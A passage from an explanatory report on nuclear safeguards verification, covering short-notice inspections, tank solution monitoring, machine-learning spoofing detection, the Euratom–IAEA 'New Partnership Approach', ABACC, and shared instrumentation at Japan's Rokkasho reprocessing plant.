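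Inspectors can also make the operator commit to its figures before it knows when they will come. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) proposed this for centrifuge enrichment plants, building on a method already used at some fuel plants. Each day the operator would enter its figures for uranium cylinders into a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer, and then keep the cylinders on site for an agreed time. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, too late for the operator to change its figures, then open the mailbox and measure a selection of the cylinders.

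The drawback for the operator is having to hold the cylinders. Boyer and colleagues calculated that it would have to hold them for 32 days with six inspections a year, but only 11 days with 18. They thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would suit both sides.

An operator making undeclared material would never enter those cylinders in the mailbox, so inspectors would have to find them connected to the process. In Boyer and colleagues' example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 per cent and needs 19 days to produce a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. It avoids the annual inventory, when it knows inspectors will be present, which leaves 351 days to choose from. With *r* random inspections, the chance that at least one falls within the 19 days is

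*P* = 1 − (1 − 19/351)<sup>*r*</sup>

Thirteen inspections give just over a 50 per cent chance of detection, which was the IAEA's goal for this material. Cameras would switch on when the IAEA announced an inspection, in case staff tried to disconnect an undeclared cylinder before the inspectors reached it.

### Tanks that check one another

In a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves from tank to tank in solution, so inspectors cannot take an item off a shelf and measure it again. But they can check the tanks against one another, as inspectors did with the paper charts at Karlsruhe. Solution monitoring tracks the level and density of the liquid in each tank by measuring the pressure at different depths through tubes that reach into the liquid. An inspector can then compare the volume one tank sent with the volume the next received.

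*Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities* (Suzuki and Burr, 2009) examined whether these comparisons could make up for a lack of secure sensors. At the Rokkasho plant in Japan, the IAEA received the pressure signal directly from 12 tanks. For another 80, it received an electronic copy of the signal from the operator's instrument, and inspectors used their own equipment to check instruments selected at random. "Self-authentication" means using the trusted tanks to test their neighbours. If the operator's data show 2,000 litres leaving a tank and a trusted tank receives 1,950, the operator has to explain the difference.

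To falsify data convincingly, an operator has to make several measurements agree. Suzuki and Burr simulated four tanks in a row, with trusted sensors only on tanks 1 and 4, and had the operator remove solution from tank 2. If the operator did nothing else, the volumes in tanks 2 and 3 were abnormally low. If it topped up tank 2 with nitric acid, the volumes looked normal, but the density and the concentrations of plutonium and uranium fell. To hide the loss, the operator would have to falsify several related measurements in both tanks and keep them consistent as the solution moved.

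That is laborious, but in the simulation the abnormal values appeared in tanks 2 and 3, whose data the operator could falsify, while tank 4 showed nothing unusual. Suzuki and Burr concluded that in a continuous flow, the effects of a loss may not travel far enough to reveal falsification in a long series of untrusted tanks.

The method works better where solution moves in batches. If a large amount disappears from one batch, the level in the trusted tank will be visibly too low when the batch arrives. An operator might block a pressure tube to hide a change in level, but the timing of the false record would then have to match every later transfer until the solution reached a trusted tank.

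Small losses over a long period are much harder to detect. Imagine that an operator removes 5 litres from each of 30 batches of 2,000 litres, a total of 150 litres. If the only error in comparing two tanks were a random 6 litres per batch, the total error after 30 batches would be about 33 litres, since random errors partly cancel, and the loss would be detectable. But if the calibrations of the two tanks differed by 0.3 per cent, the comparison would be wrong by 6 litres in the same direction every time. After 30 batches the error would be 180 litres, enough to hide the loss. Suzuki and Burr reached the same conclusion about slow losses by simulating 30 batches over a year.

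They also used game theory to ask whether fear of discovery at the trusted tanks would deter the operator. In their model, the untrusted tank remained the more attractive place to cheat even as the operator grew more anxious. They said further work was needed to establish a deterrent effect. They still believed solution monitoring could replace material accounting where accounting works poorly, which seems optimistic because slow losses are a problem for both methods.

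Inspectors can also check measurements at a reprocessing plant against what they know about the reactor where the fuel was used. A reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium, and the mix of isotopes depends on the kind of reactor and how its operator ran it. *Fuel reprocessing data validation using the isotope correlation technique* describes combining these patterns with the ratio of plutonium to uranium in the dissolved fuel, as an independent check on how much material entered the plant. An operator who understated the plutonium would also have to make the isotope measurements consistent with both the false figure and what inspectors knew about the reactor.

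### Software that looks for falsified signals

An inspector can write down the rule that connects two tanks, but a plant may have hundreds of signals whose relationships are less obvious. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, explored whether software could learn these relationships and detect tampering. They reported that inspectors still made only limited use of operators' data, partly because it was hard to establish that nobody had altered the data. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework*, compared four machine-learning methods on an experimental loop at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. One of the methods checks whether signals still depend on each other in the normal way.

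Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025), in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*, used data from a small research reactor at Purdue University. They inserted recordings of real shutdowns into data from periods when the reactor was running at high power, so that it appeared to have shut down. In the simplest version, they falsified only the neutron count, which indicates the reactor's power. In the hardest, they falsified five signals, including the positions of all three control rods, but did not change the signals that show whether each rod is moving.

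A neural network trained only on normal operation predicted the neutron count five seconds ahead. The system raised an alarm if the average gap between prediction and reading became too large over the last five seconds or the last minute. It classified 93 per cent of the seconds correctly in the falsified datasets, which included genuine data around each false shutdown, and gave false alarms less than 1 per cent of the time in normal datasets. It caught about 81 per cent of the seconds that Dahm and colleagues counted as falsified. It missed mainly the start of each episode, when the false shutdown had not yet begun and the inserted data still resembled the real data. Once the false power level began to drop, the system detected the falsification every time.

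Simple rules then helped identify which signals were false. In the hardest case, the recorded rod positions changed while the untouched signals showed that the rods were still. This contradiction appeared in 94 per cent of the anomalous data points, so the rules depended heavily on a signal the attacker had left alone.

Dahm and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the detection system, which is reasonable for an outside hacker but not for an operator under IAEA safeguards. An operator could obtain the software and practise against it. The operator would also supply the "normal" training data, so the network could learn to treat a falsification present from the start as normal. And if the operator replayed every signal from a single real shutdown, the signals would agree with one another.

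Inspectors could expose such a replay by using a sensor that the operator could not falsify, or by introducing something that no old recording could contain. Dahm and colleagues describe earlier research on "watermarking", in which engineers add a small disturbance with a known pattern to the process and check that it appears in the readings. This resembles the random tests at the Fast Critical Assembly, except that it disturbs the process itself and makes the plant harder to control efficiently. The operator would have to accept less efficient control, and the inspectors would have to keep the pattern secret from the people running the plant.

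## Euratom and the IAEA: two inspectorates sharing instruments

In the European Union, Euratom and the IAEA both have a duty to check measurements. They inspect many of the same plants, often on the same day and with the same instruments. Repeating everything Euratom did would waste the IAEA's money and inspectors' time and burden operators, but if the IAEA simply accepted Euratom's results, it would depend on a body whose findings it is supposed to verify. The two organisations have been looking for a workable compromise since the 1970s.

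### An inspectorate that the IAEA also has to check

Euratom's powers come from a treaty that entered into force in 1958, twelve years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, analyses these powers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The Commission exercises them and must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its declared use. Its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice to order it, and the President must decide within three days.

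The Commission can also impose sanctions on operators, ranging from a warning to taking away their nuclear material. Between 1990 and 2006 it did so in eight cases, seven of which ended in warnings. In the other, it placed the German fuel company ANF under administration. The IAEA has no such authority over operators. If it cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, its Board of Governors can report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which is a much slower and more political remedy.

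Euratom is therefore the stronger inspectorate in dealing with operators. But its founding treaty also gives it the task of helping nuclear industries grow, and makes it the nominal owner of the fissile material in the EU. Mildenstein argues that Euratom's inspections are as independent as possible because it employs the inspectors directly, without influence from any member state. That protects an inspection in Belgium from interference by the Belgian government. But the IAEA's conclusions also have to convince countries outside the EU, which might still wonder how readily Euratom would report something that embarrassed all of its members.

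### The terms of the 1973 agreement

In April 1973 Euratom and seven of its member states without nuclear weapons signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agreement, known as INFCIRC/193 (*The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany …*, 1973), closely follows the IAEA's model, but Euratom's safeguards system takes the place of a national one. The IAEA must therefore verify Euratom's findings, partly through independent measurements and observations, while taking due account of how effective Euratom's safeguards are and avoiding unnecessary duplication.

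Euratom collects the operators' reports and inspects their plants, and it also sends the IAEA the accounts that the IAEA checks.

The agreement caps the IAEA's routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly maximum in person-days is

30 × √*E*

where *E* is the plant's inventory or annual throughput in kilograms of plutonium, whichever is greater. The ceiling never falls below 450 days. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium could thus receive up to 900 person-days of inspection. For a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel, the maximum is 100 + 0.4*E*, and *E* is the mass of uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. For 1,000 tonnes enriched to 3 per cent, *E* is 900, which gives 460 person-days.

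A protocol to the agreement lets the two sides set lower limits for each plant, which apply only while Euratom keeps supplying its reports and carrying out its agreed share of inspections. If Euratom cut back, the IAEA would have grounds to ask for more.

Under the same protocol, the IAEA inspects at the same time as Euratom and relies on watching Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough for its purposes. It can go beyond watching if the two sides agreed to it beforehand, or if an unforeseen need is essential and urgent. Euratom sends the IAEA a list of the items due for inspection so that the IAEA can decide, on statistical grounds, whether to attend. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the others. The IAEA's samples come from the same randomly selected batches as Euratom's.

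This gives the IAEA plenty of information, but most of it comes through Euratom. The list of items, for example, is based on what the operator has told Euratom. Inspectors can find false entries by checking items picked at random from the list, but this won't reveal a container that was left off it.

### Why watching proved expensive

At plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the two inspectorates worked under an "observation" arrangement. According to Mildenstein, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom to follow what Euratom's staff were doing. At enrichment plants, and wherever there was fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors from both bodies formed joint teams.

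Both arrangements used a great deal of labour. Sven Thorstensen and Kaluba Chitumbo, who managed the IAEA's inspections in the region, estimated in *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995) that Euratom and the IAEA together took more than 600 samples for analysis in 1990, when about half as many would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing two different video surveillance systems.

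Observation was also a fairly weak check for the effort it took. An IAEA inspector who watched a Euratom colleague weigh a container could confirm that the colleague followed the procedure and recorded the displayed weight correctly, but not that the scale was accurate, because both inspectors relied on the same reading.

In September 1991 the two organisations set up a working group, which recommended ending both arrangements. On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed an agreement in Brussels to replace them with the New Partnership Approach. In its own assessment after five years, Euratom said that under the old system the IAEA had put far more inspection effort into Euratom's plants than into plants elsewhere, and had wasted its resources. It said the new arrangements avoided duplicated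 work and still let each body reach its own conclusions.

### One job, one person

The central rule of the partnership is "one job, one person". If a task needs only one inspector, either body supplies that inspector and the other does not send someone to watch. Joint teams had often worked this way informally. The two bodies also agreed to use common instruments and procedures, share laboratories, and cooperate on research and training.

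The arrangement for light-water reactors that do not use mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium, shows how this works. There were 40 such reactors in the states concerned. Each reactor has one full inventory check a year and three shorter inspections at quarterly intervals. A single inspector from either organisation can carry out a quarterly inspection. Between visits, sealed surveillance units record what happens around the fuel.

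Euratom's inspectors may install and remove these units without an IAEA inspector present. Someone could therefore place a unit in a quiet storage hall and later present its pictures as a record of a different hall. The pictures would be genuine and the unit's seal intact. To prevent this substitution, the partners fitted the units with devices that record where inspectors install and remove them, so the IAEA can check the location as well as the pictures.

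The location record is only as reliable as the device that makes it, and in 1995 engineers were still working on a tamper-indicating device for one of the surveillance systems. The IAEA would have had less protection against a dishonest partner wherever it used that system.

Staff from both bodies then review the pictures together in Luxembourg, where Euratom's safeguards staff are based. This is better for the IAEA than receiving a summary, because its staff can notice things Euratom's staff missed. Later cameras had a separate encryption key for each inspectorate, which made it easier to review the same pictures independently. The IAEA also allows partners to keep shared equipment under common seals instead of IAEA seals.

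Quality-control measures are meant to keep the IAEA from becoming dependent on Euratom's inspectors when the two share work. The IAEA could repeat a random sample of Euratom's work, but, as with checks on an operator's results, this would expose widespread errors much more reliably than a few well-chosen false results.

Remeasuring would not reveal an error if both inspectorates used the same faulty instrument. Like the model agreement, INFCIRC/193 lets IAEA inspectors check the calibration of instruments and use their own equipment. They can also have a laboratory analyse the IAEA's standard samples, which would expose an error at a shared laboratory unless its staff recognised the samples.

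### How far inspection effort fell

The IAEA measures its effort in person-days of inspection, each of which is a day when one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours. Thorstensen and Chitumbo reported these changes:

| Where the IAEA inspected | Person-days a year before | Person-days a year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MOX fuel plant | about 650 | 330 | 49% |
| Second MOX fuel plant | about 410 | 290 | 29% |
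| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | 86% |
| All plants under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | 60% |

Only part of this reduction was due to the partnership. Two large plants had shut down, which explains some of the fall in the total, and the first MOX plant was not fully operating. Inspectors there had also dropped a demanding scheme for tracking individual mixes of material through the plant, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo attributed the saving to that change.

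The other two plants are better evidence. At the German plant, the IAEA limited its inspections mainly to those its own criteria required, and sent one inspector to each interim inspection. It also normally sent one inspector to the second MOX plant. The partners expected the IAEA's effort at one MOX plant to fall to as little as 150 days once all the planned instruments were in place, because inspectors would then need to be there only four or five days a month instead of continuously.

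The three plants account for 825 of the 1,800 person-days that the IAEA saved. The rest came from other plants, including the two that closed. The figures cover only the IAEA's own inspectors, so the savings would include any work that shifted to Euratom's staff, as well as work eliminated when a Euratom inspector handled alone a task that two people had previously attended.

### Partnership or delegation

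Blix had anticipated the objection that the IAEA was handing its job to someone else. In June 1992 he told the Board of Governors that member states would accept a genuine partnership but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". A genuine partnership had to guarantee the IAEA access to all necessary information and enable it to draw independent conclusions.

The reactor cameras come close to meeting Blix's standard. Euratom's inspector carries and installs the camera, but the IAEA sees the original pictures and has some evidence of where the camera was. If Euratom's inspector reported that nothing had happened, the IAEA could look at the pictures and disagree.

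A quarterly inspection by a lone Euratom inspector is harder to defend. If the inspector counts the fuel assemblies in a pond and reports 412, the IAEA can compare that number with the operator's records and the camera pictures, but it cannot go back and watch the count. Reliable records and pictures should reveal an error. Without them, the IAEA would be relying on Euratom's word.

The practical test is whether the IAEA could discover that Euratom had made a mistake or concealed something. This is easier when Euratom doesn't know about an inspection in advance. Mildenstein reports that in 2020 and 2021 IAEA inspectors carried out some unannounced inspections alone, without notifying the Commission.

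Mildenstein also describes a case in which IAEA inspectors found undeclared nuclear material at a site in an EU member state. The operator had reported the material as used up, discharged to the environment or moved to waste, which removed it from the accounts, but it was still on the site in poor storage. She thinks this was probably unreliable bookkeeping and not diversion. The IAEA passed on its findings, and the Commission issued a formal warning in June 2021.

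The case is a good argument for keeping two inspectorates. The IAEA's inspectors found the material, and the Commission had the legal power to penalise the operator. But the IAEA found it through the wider access rights it had gained in 2004, which are separate from the New Partnership Approach. The case gives little reason to think the shared routine inspections would have found the material.

Mildenstein also advises caution about the IAEA applying "one job, one person" by sending its own inspector and leaving Euratom out entirely. She thinks this could conflict with INFCIRC/193, which requires the two bodies to coordinate their routine inspections. A state that values Euratom's role could therefore object to the IAEA working alone, just as a state outside the EU could object to the IAEA relying on Euratom.

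### How Euratom deals with the operator's equipment

Like the IAEA, Euratom uses instruments in plants it does not run. Even if the two inspectorates trust each other, an operator could give them a false reading.

*Authentication of Installed Instrumentation and Validation of Operators Equipment for Safeguards Use* (Smith, Chare and colleagues, 1990) describes how Euratom's safeguards staff had evaluated, field-tested, bought and calibrated many instruments over the previous five years and begun using them in routine inspections. Some were permanently installed, such as automatic stations that measured the flow of nuclear material and systems that monitored storage areas. Euratom had to authenticate these because they stayed in the plant when its inspectors left.

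Smith and colleagues treated validation of the operator's own equipment, including its software, as a separate topic. An inspectorate that owns an instrument can choose the design and try to prevent anyone from changing it. If the operator owns the instrument, the inspectorate must first find out whether it works as the operator claims. Even a successful validation is out of date once the operator changes the software, so the inspectorate also needs a way to detect changes.

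Euratom's validation of an operator's instrument also saves the IAEA only some of the work. To base a conclusion on the instrument, the IAEA needs to know what Euratom tested and be able to repeat some of it, because a certificate would show only that Euratom was satisfied.

For chemical analysis, Euratom put its own laboratories inside operators' sites. At the Sellafield reprocessing site in north-west England, a laboratory designed for Euratom could deliver results within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*. Fewer samples had to cross Europe, and the operator handled them very little. This shortened the time in which someone could dilute or swap a sample.

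A second laboratory operates inside the French reprocessing plant at La Hague. The Joint Research Centre reports that its staff often have to develop equipment for the laboratory because suitable commercial products are rarely available. Independence from the operator is expensive here, since Euratom needs a building, specialised instruments and scientists to run them. An on-site laboratory makes most sense at large reprocessing plants, where inspectors need many samples and cannot wait weeks for the results.

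### New powers and new rules

The partnership rested on verifying declared material. An additional protocol that entered into force for the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states on 30 April 2004 gave the IAEA more tools for finding undeclared material. The agency can visit more places, sometimes with less than two hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. Mildenstein describes Euratom's role in finding undeclared material as little more than that of an information broker between its member states and the IAEA.

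The IAEA then began to replace some scheduled inspections with random ones at short notice. These are harder for an operator to prepare for, but also for both inspectorates to attend. Euratom has to take part, and the IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice, so Euratom keeps inspectors on standby. Euratom counted 82 unannounced and short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some of them at the IAEA's request.

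Euratom and the IAEA have nevertheless continued to work together routinely. In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who carried out 1,167 inspections, about 60 per cent of them jointly with the IAEA. The two bodies also shared the cost of verification equipment.

The IAEA now plans its inspections around each state as a whole, which further complicates its partnership with Euratom. Euratom's powers mainly concern operators and don't cover everything the IAEA considers about a state. Mildenstein concludes that the partnership and the newer approach can coexist, but that the two bodies will have to revise some of their working papers. She adds that these papers have less legal weight than the formal attachments to the safeguards agreement, which set out inspections at each plant. A practical agreement to share a camera cannot override those attachments.

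The EU has also changed what operators must tell Euratom, and when. Under the earlier rules, operators of major plants had to submit preliminary design information at least 200 days before construction and fuller information at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC (2022), warned that meeting these deadlines did not ensure the best safeguards. By then an operator might already have chosen the cable routes and left no room for a camera.

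A 2022 evaluation found the old regulation successful but gradually less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed (European Commission, 2025). Its replacement, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), calls for planners to consider safeguards early in the design of a new plant or a major modification. New deadlines and forms for complex plants will put this "safeguards-by-design" into practice, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum (available through EU Monitor). The regulation also moves reporting online and reduces the requirements for operators whose material would be of little use for weapons.

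The regulation has applied since July 2025, but parts of it take effect later. According to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a page from the Lithuanian nuclear regulator VATESI, the new questionnaires on plant design have applied since 16 December 2025, while most of the new accounting forms will apply only from 16 October 2028. Earlier design information should give inspectors a better chance to ask for a protected sensor before a plant is built, but it does not establish whether the IAEA can trust that sensor. INFCIRC/193 still governs how the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings.

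### The Argentine-Brazilian agency

Argentina and Brazil have a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Their joint agency, ABACC, accounts for nuclear material in both countries and inspects their plants. On 13 December 1991, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement that provides for joint inspections by the two agencies (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012, *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*).

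The terms of the safeguards agreement between Argentina, Brazil, their joint inspectorate ABACC and the IAEA closely resemble those of INFCIRC/193, Euratom's agreement with the IAEA. According to NTI, a US nuclear security organisation, the IAEA verifies the results of the two countries' common accounting system, makes independent measurements and takes account of the system's effectiveness. ABACC and the IAEA must avoid unnecessary duplication, and each should draw its own conclusions.

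ABACC answers to only two states, Argentina and Brazil. Each has a strong reason to watch the other, which may make their mutual inspections rigorous. But two governments could also secretly collude more easily than all the members of the EU could, so the IAEA's own measurements may matter even more in Argentina and Brazil than in the EU.

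## Rokkasho and J-MOX: joint use at plant scale

Euratom and the IAEA share instruments across many plants. At Rokkasho, in northern Japan, the IAEA had to share dozens of systems in a single plant with both the national inspectorate and the operator. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL) began building the reprocessing plant in 1993, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. According to Johnson and Ehinger's *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (2010), the IAEA's only starting points were Karlsruhe, which handled about 30 tonnes a year, and a plant at Tokai that handled about 100.

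The spent fuel Rokkasho would process in a year would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). The IAEA wants to be able to detect a loss of 8 kg, a thousandth of that amount. Planners accepted from the start that inspectors' measurements would not be sensitive enough to reveal such a loss in time, so they relied mainly on continuous monitoring. Instruments would track the material from the spent fuel pond to the final store to confirm that JNFL was running the plant as declared.

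This took more than 50 measurement and monitoring systems, which produce hundreds of signals, and about 70 surveillance cameras. Johnson and Ehinger judge that the IAEA could not have afforded all this by itself. In some places there was no room for separate sets of equipment, and JNFL would permanently close many of the cells that held the tanks and pipes. The plant is also far from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. Ehinger and Johnson suggest that at a more accessible site the agency could have relied more on inspectors and less on expensive unattended equipment.

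### What LASCAR advised

The LASCAR forum, which Japan largely funded, ended in 1992, the year before construction began at Rokkasho. Its members preferred independent instruments and would accept the operator's only with proper authentication. They also recommended unattended monitoring, computerised data collection and an on-site laboratory for inspectors. For material that would be hard to reach and measure again, they wanted two separate forms of containment or surveillance.

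Ehinger and Johnson also report that LASCAR recommended joint use, preferably of the operator's systems, to save money and space. This is hard to reconcile with a preference for independence. A planner with a tight budget could easily read it as advice to share by default, and the partners ended up sharing nearly everything. Some of LASCAR's recommendations also cost more and were technically harder to implement than its members had expected.

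### Who uses which system

Ehinger and Johnson group the main safeguards equipment into 18 systems, plus the software that analyses data from the tanks. The Japanese inspectorate in the table consists of the government's Japan Safeguards Office and the Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-governmental body that carries out most of the state's inspections.

| Users | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
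| IAEA and Japanese inspectorate | 12 | Cameras above the spent fuel ponds; detectors that measure finished plutonium canisters; pressure sensors on 12 important tanks |
| IAEA, Japanese inspectorate and JNFL | 5 | Neutron detectors on glove boxes; sensors on another 80 tanks |
| IAEA alone | 1 | Portable detector and scale for bottles of uranium |

Johnson and Ehinger want protection even for systems that the IAEA shares only with the Japanese inspectorate, because the state could use its knowledge of these systems to help the operator.

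Two parties can share a system and still measure in different ways. Dissolving the fuel leaves empty metal tubes, called hulls, which hold small residues of plutonium. JNFL measures these residues with an active method, which uses an external radiation source. The inspectors' counters passively detect neutrons from curium, another element in the residue, and the inspectors infer the amount of plutonium from the ratio of the two elements in the dissolved fuel. If that ratio is 300 grams of plutonium per gram of curium, a drum of hulls measured at 0.01 grams of curium would hold about 3 grams of plutonium. A mistake in one method is unlikely to produce the same mistake in the other.

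But the inspectors also need the right ratio of plutonium to curium. For the hulls, they get it by analysing a sample of the dissolved fuel in the on-site laboratory. For some crates of low-level waste, JNFL supplies the ratio based on the building the waste came from. If that ratio is wrong, the inspectors will calculate the wrong amount of plutonium even if they can trust the neutron count.

The partners originally planned to share JNFL's instrument for measuring drums of plutonium waste as well, but they could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Inspectors instead remeasure randomly chosen drums with a portable gamma-ray detector. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes and should detect less than a gram of plutonium. Sharing the operator's instrument makes little sense where inspectors can reach the material this easily.

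### Three grades of trust in a tank

The liquid in Rokkasho's tanks is too radioactive for anyone to approach, so inspectors infer its volume from pressure. To calibrate a tank, technicians add known amounts of liquid, record the pressure after each addition, and derive an equation that converts pressure into volume. Any error in the equation carries into every later volume measurement. In a tank that handled all of the plant's plutonium, an error of 0.2 per cent would amount to 16 kg of plutonium a year.

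JNFL had hundreds of tanks to calibrate. The IAEA decided that just under 100 mattered for safeguards and divided them by importance. For the less important tanks, it derived its own equations from JNFL's calibration data. For the more important tanks, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently. For the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

The IAEA derived its own equations, which let it catch errors in JNFL's calculations but not false data. Inspectors who watched a run saw the figures for themselves, and three runs also showed whether the results were repeatable. The IAEA spent most of its effort on the tanks where an error would do the most damage. Johnson and Ehinger still found the work slow and demanding.

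The IAEA similarly reserved independent sensors for the 12 most important process tanks, while the other 80 have only JNFL's sensors. During commissioning, the independent sensors measured volume to within 0.05 per cent.

Even the independent sensors depend on parts that JNFL built. They connect to tubes that carry air down into the liquid, and the pressure needed to push bubbles out of a tube indicates the depth of the liquid above its opening. The tank where inspectors first measure the dissolved fuel accurately was so important that Japanese engineers built an exact copy to test beforehand, but they missed a serious flaw. Commissioning showed that air was collecting under the protective sheaths that kept the tubes steady during mixing, which distorted the pressure. At the IAEA's request, JNFL cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money. Nobody had tampered with anything, and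 authenticating the sensor's data would not have revealed the fault.

It will be hard to repeat the calibrations under the same conditions. Technicians often set up their equipment inside cells that JNFL would later close, so future checks will have to send liquid in from outside, sometimes through different pipes. Johnson and Ehinger recommend building permanent calibration equipment into future plants. Inspectors also recorded the layout of pipes and cells with a laser scanner so they could check for later changes, but the scanner would need modification before anyone could take it back into contaminated areas.

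### Following a sample through the operator's pipes

Inspectors need to know both the volume of liquid in a tank and how much plutonium each litre contains. To measure the plutonium they need samples, which they collect with JNFL's automatic equipment. The IAEA developed the Automatic Sampling Authentication System to check that each sample comes from the right tank and that nobody interferes with it on the way to the laboratory.

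The sample travels in a "jug", a plastic vial with a vacuum inside it, held in an outer cartridge. A machine reserved for the inspectors' jugs sends an empty one through a pneumatic tube to one of 23 sampling benches, each of which can serve up to 24 tanks. A needle at the bench pierces the vial's seal, and the vacuum draws in liquid from the chosen tank. The jug then travels through the tubes to the inspectors' laboratory.

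JNFL has sensors along the tubes to make sure jugs take the right route and do not get stuck. The inspectorates added their own sensors at strategic points to record when each jug passes and how long it takes to travel between the feeding machine, the bench and the laboratory. Jugs move at about 20 metres a second, so a 600-metre journey should take about 30 seconds. If someone stopped a jug for two minutes to dilute its contents, the delay would be obvious. These timing records make it much harder to carry out the kind of interception that Cipiti and colleagues imagined at their hypothetical plant.

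Inspectors cannot tell from the timing whether the liquid was representative of the tank or whether some of it had evaporated. Johnson and Ehinger want designers of future plants to look again at both evaporation and the risk of tampering during sampling.

Sharing JNFL's equipment also makes it harder for inspectors to surprise the operator. The system can sample only a few tanks at once, and the inspectorates have to schedule samples well in advance. JNFL gives the command that sends each jug to its bench, so it knows which tank they have chosen. The equipment's limits kept the IAEA from taking enough random samples for a single monthly check of the plant's contents, so it switched to smaller checks about every ten days. More frequent checks leave less time for a loss to go undetected, but they do not restore the advantage of an unannounced sample.

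### The shared laboratory and its backup

The IAEA and Japan have jointly run the on-site laboratory since 2005. Staff from the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center analyse samples together or separately, and each organisation evaluates the results for itself. The laboratory can analyse larger samples than the dried ones inspectors would otherwise send to the IAEA's laboratory near Vienna, and it produces equally good results much sooner. JNFL also has less paperwork and fewer inspection samples to prepare.

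Each inspectorate needs to be sure that the other cannot change its results. Ehinger and Johnson want procedures for tracking samples and analyses and for controlling the instruments and software. They also want the partners to agree on which data the IAEA will share with the state. These questions come up every day in a jointly run laboratory, whereas an inspectorate sharing a camera can settle many of them when installing it.

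The partners also need a plan for when the laboratory is unavailable, because if it closed while the plant was running, there would be too many samples to ship elsewhere. *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023) describes JNFL's decision to work with both inspectorates on using JNFL's own laboratory instead. JNFL designed that laboratory to control the process and keep its accounts, not to check those accounts for inspectors. Kikuchi and colleagues list authenticating samples and analytical procedures among the difficulties.

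The inspectorates already know something about how well JNFL's laboratory works. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes joint reviews that began in 2012. Specialists from JNFL, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities examined the laboratory's quality system, watched demonstrations and compared its results with those of other laboratories.

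These reviews can show that JNFL's staff can measure plutonium accurately, but not that they reported a particular sample honestly. In an emergency, JNFL would produce the evidence that the IAEA uses to check JNFL's own declaration. Inspectors could reduce this problem by watching the analyses, submitting samples of known composition, or keeping part of each sample to analyse once their own laboratory reopened. The last option seems especially useful, because JNFL's staff would know that inspectors might later repeat any of their measurements.

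### Why sharing cost so much

Most of the joint-use systems at Rokkasho were originally designed with little or no authentication. Johnson and Ehinger report that bringing them up to the IAEA's requirements significantly raised their total cost, and that earlier coordination with developers and proper vulnerability tests could have avoided much of the work. They conclude that systems with a single owner may be a better choice where possible. In 2009 they had recommended more strongly that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent systems wherever they could. They also thought that equipment owned and controlled by the IAEA might have been cheaper in the end.

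Johnson and Ehinger give no figures for the retrofits, so it is impossible to tell how much of the saving from joint use was lost. They also acknowledge that the IAEA could not afford a full set of its own equipment, and that some places in a plant will only ever have room for one instrument. Their advice makes most sense if it means that the partners should consider separate instruments first, and include the cost of authentication when judging whether sharing is cheaper.

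Poor timing explains part of the expense. Policy Paper 20, which set the IAEA's conditions for joint use, took effect in 2006, thirteen years after construction began. *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2023) dates the first tests with radioactive material to the same year. The Nuclear Regulation Authority cites JNFL's early release of design information as good practice, and it helped the IAEA plan its work. But the IAEA could not yet specify what it needed, and JNFL's contracts made the design very hard to change. The IAEA also started too late on its data collection and evaluation software. JNFL's declarations then needed a new format and a new method of transmission, and both changes were expensive.

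The partners also did not always choose the most efficient equipment. They installed cameras in some places where Johnson and Ehinger think a more inventive automatic system might have worked. If each of 70 cameras took a picture every five minutes, inspectors would have about 20,000 pictures a day to review. Software can pick out the interesting ones, but Johnson and Ehinger report that the review still took a great deal of time.

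The IAEA's 2019 guidance, *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, encourages designers to consider safeguards from the first concept onwards, partly to avoid costly retrofits. This early planning is voluntary and adds no new requirements, so it depends on operators seeing that early changes are in their interest.

### A committee before the equipment

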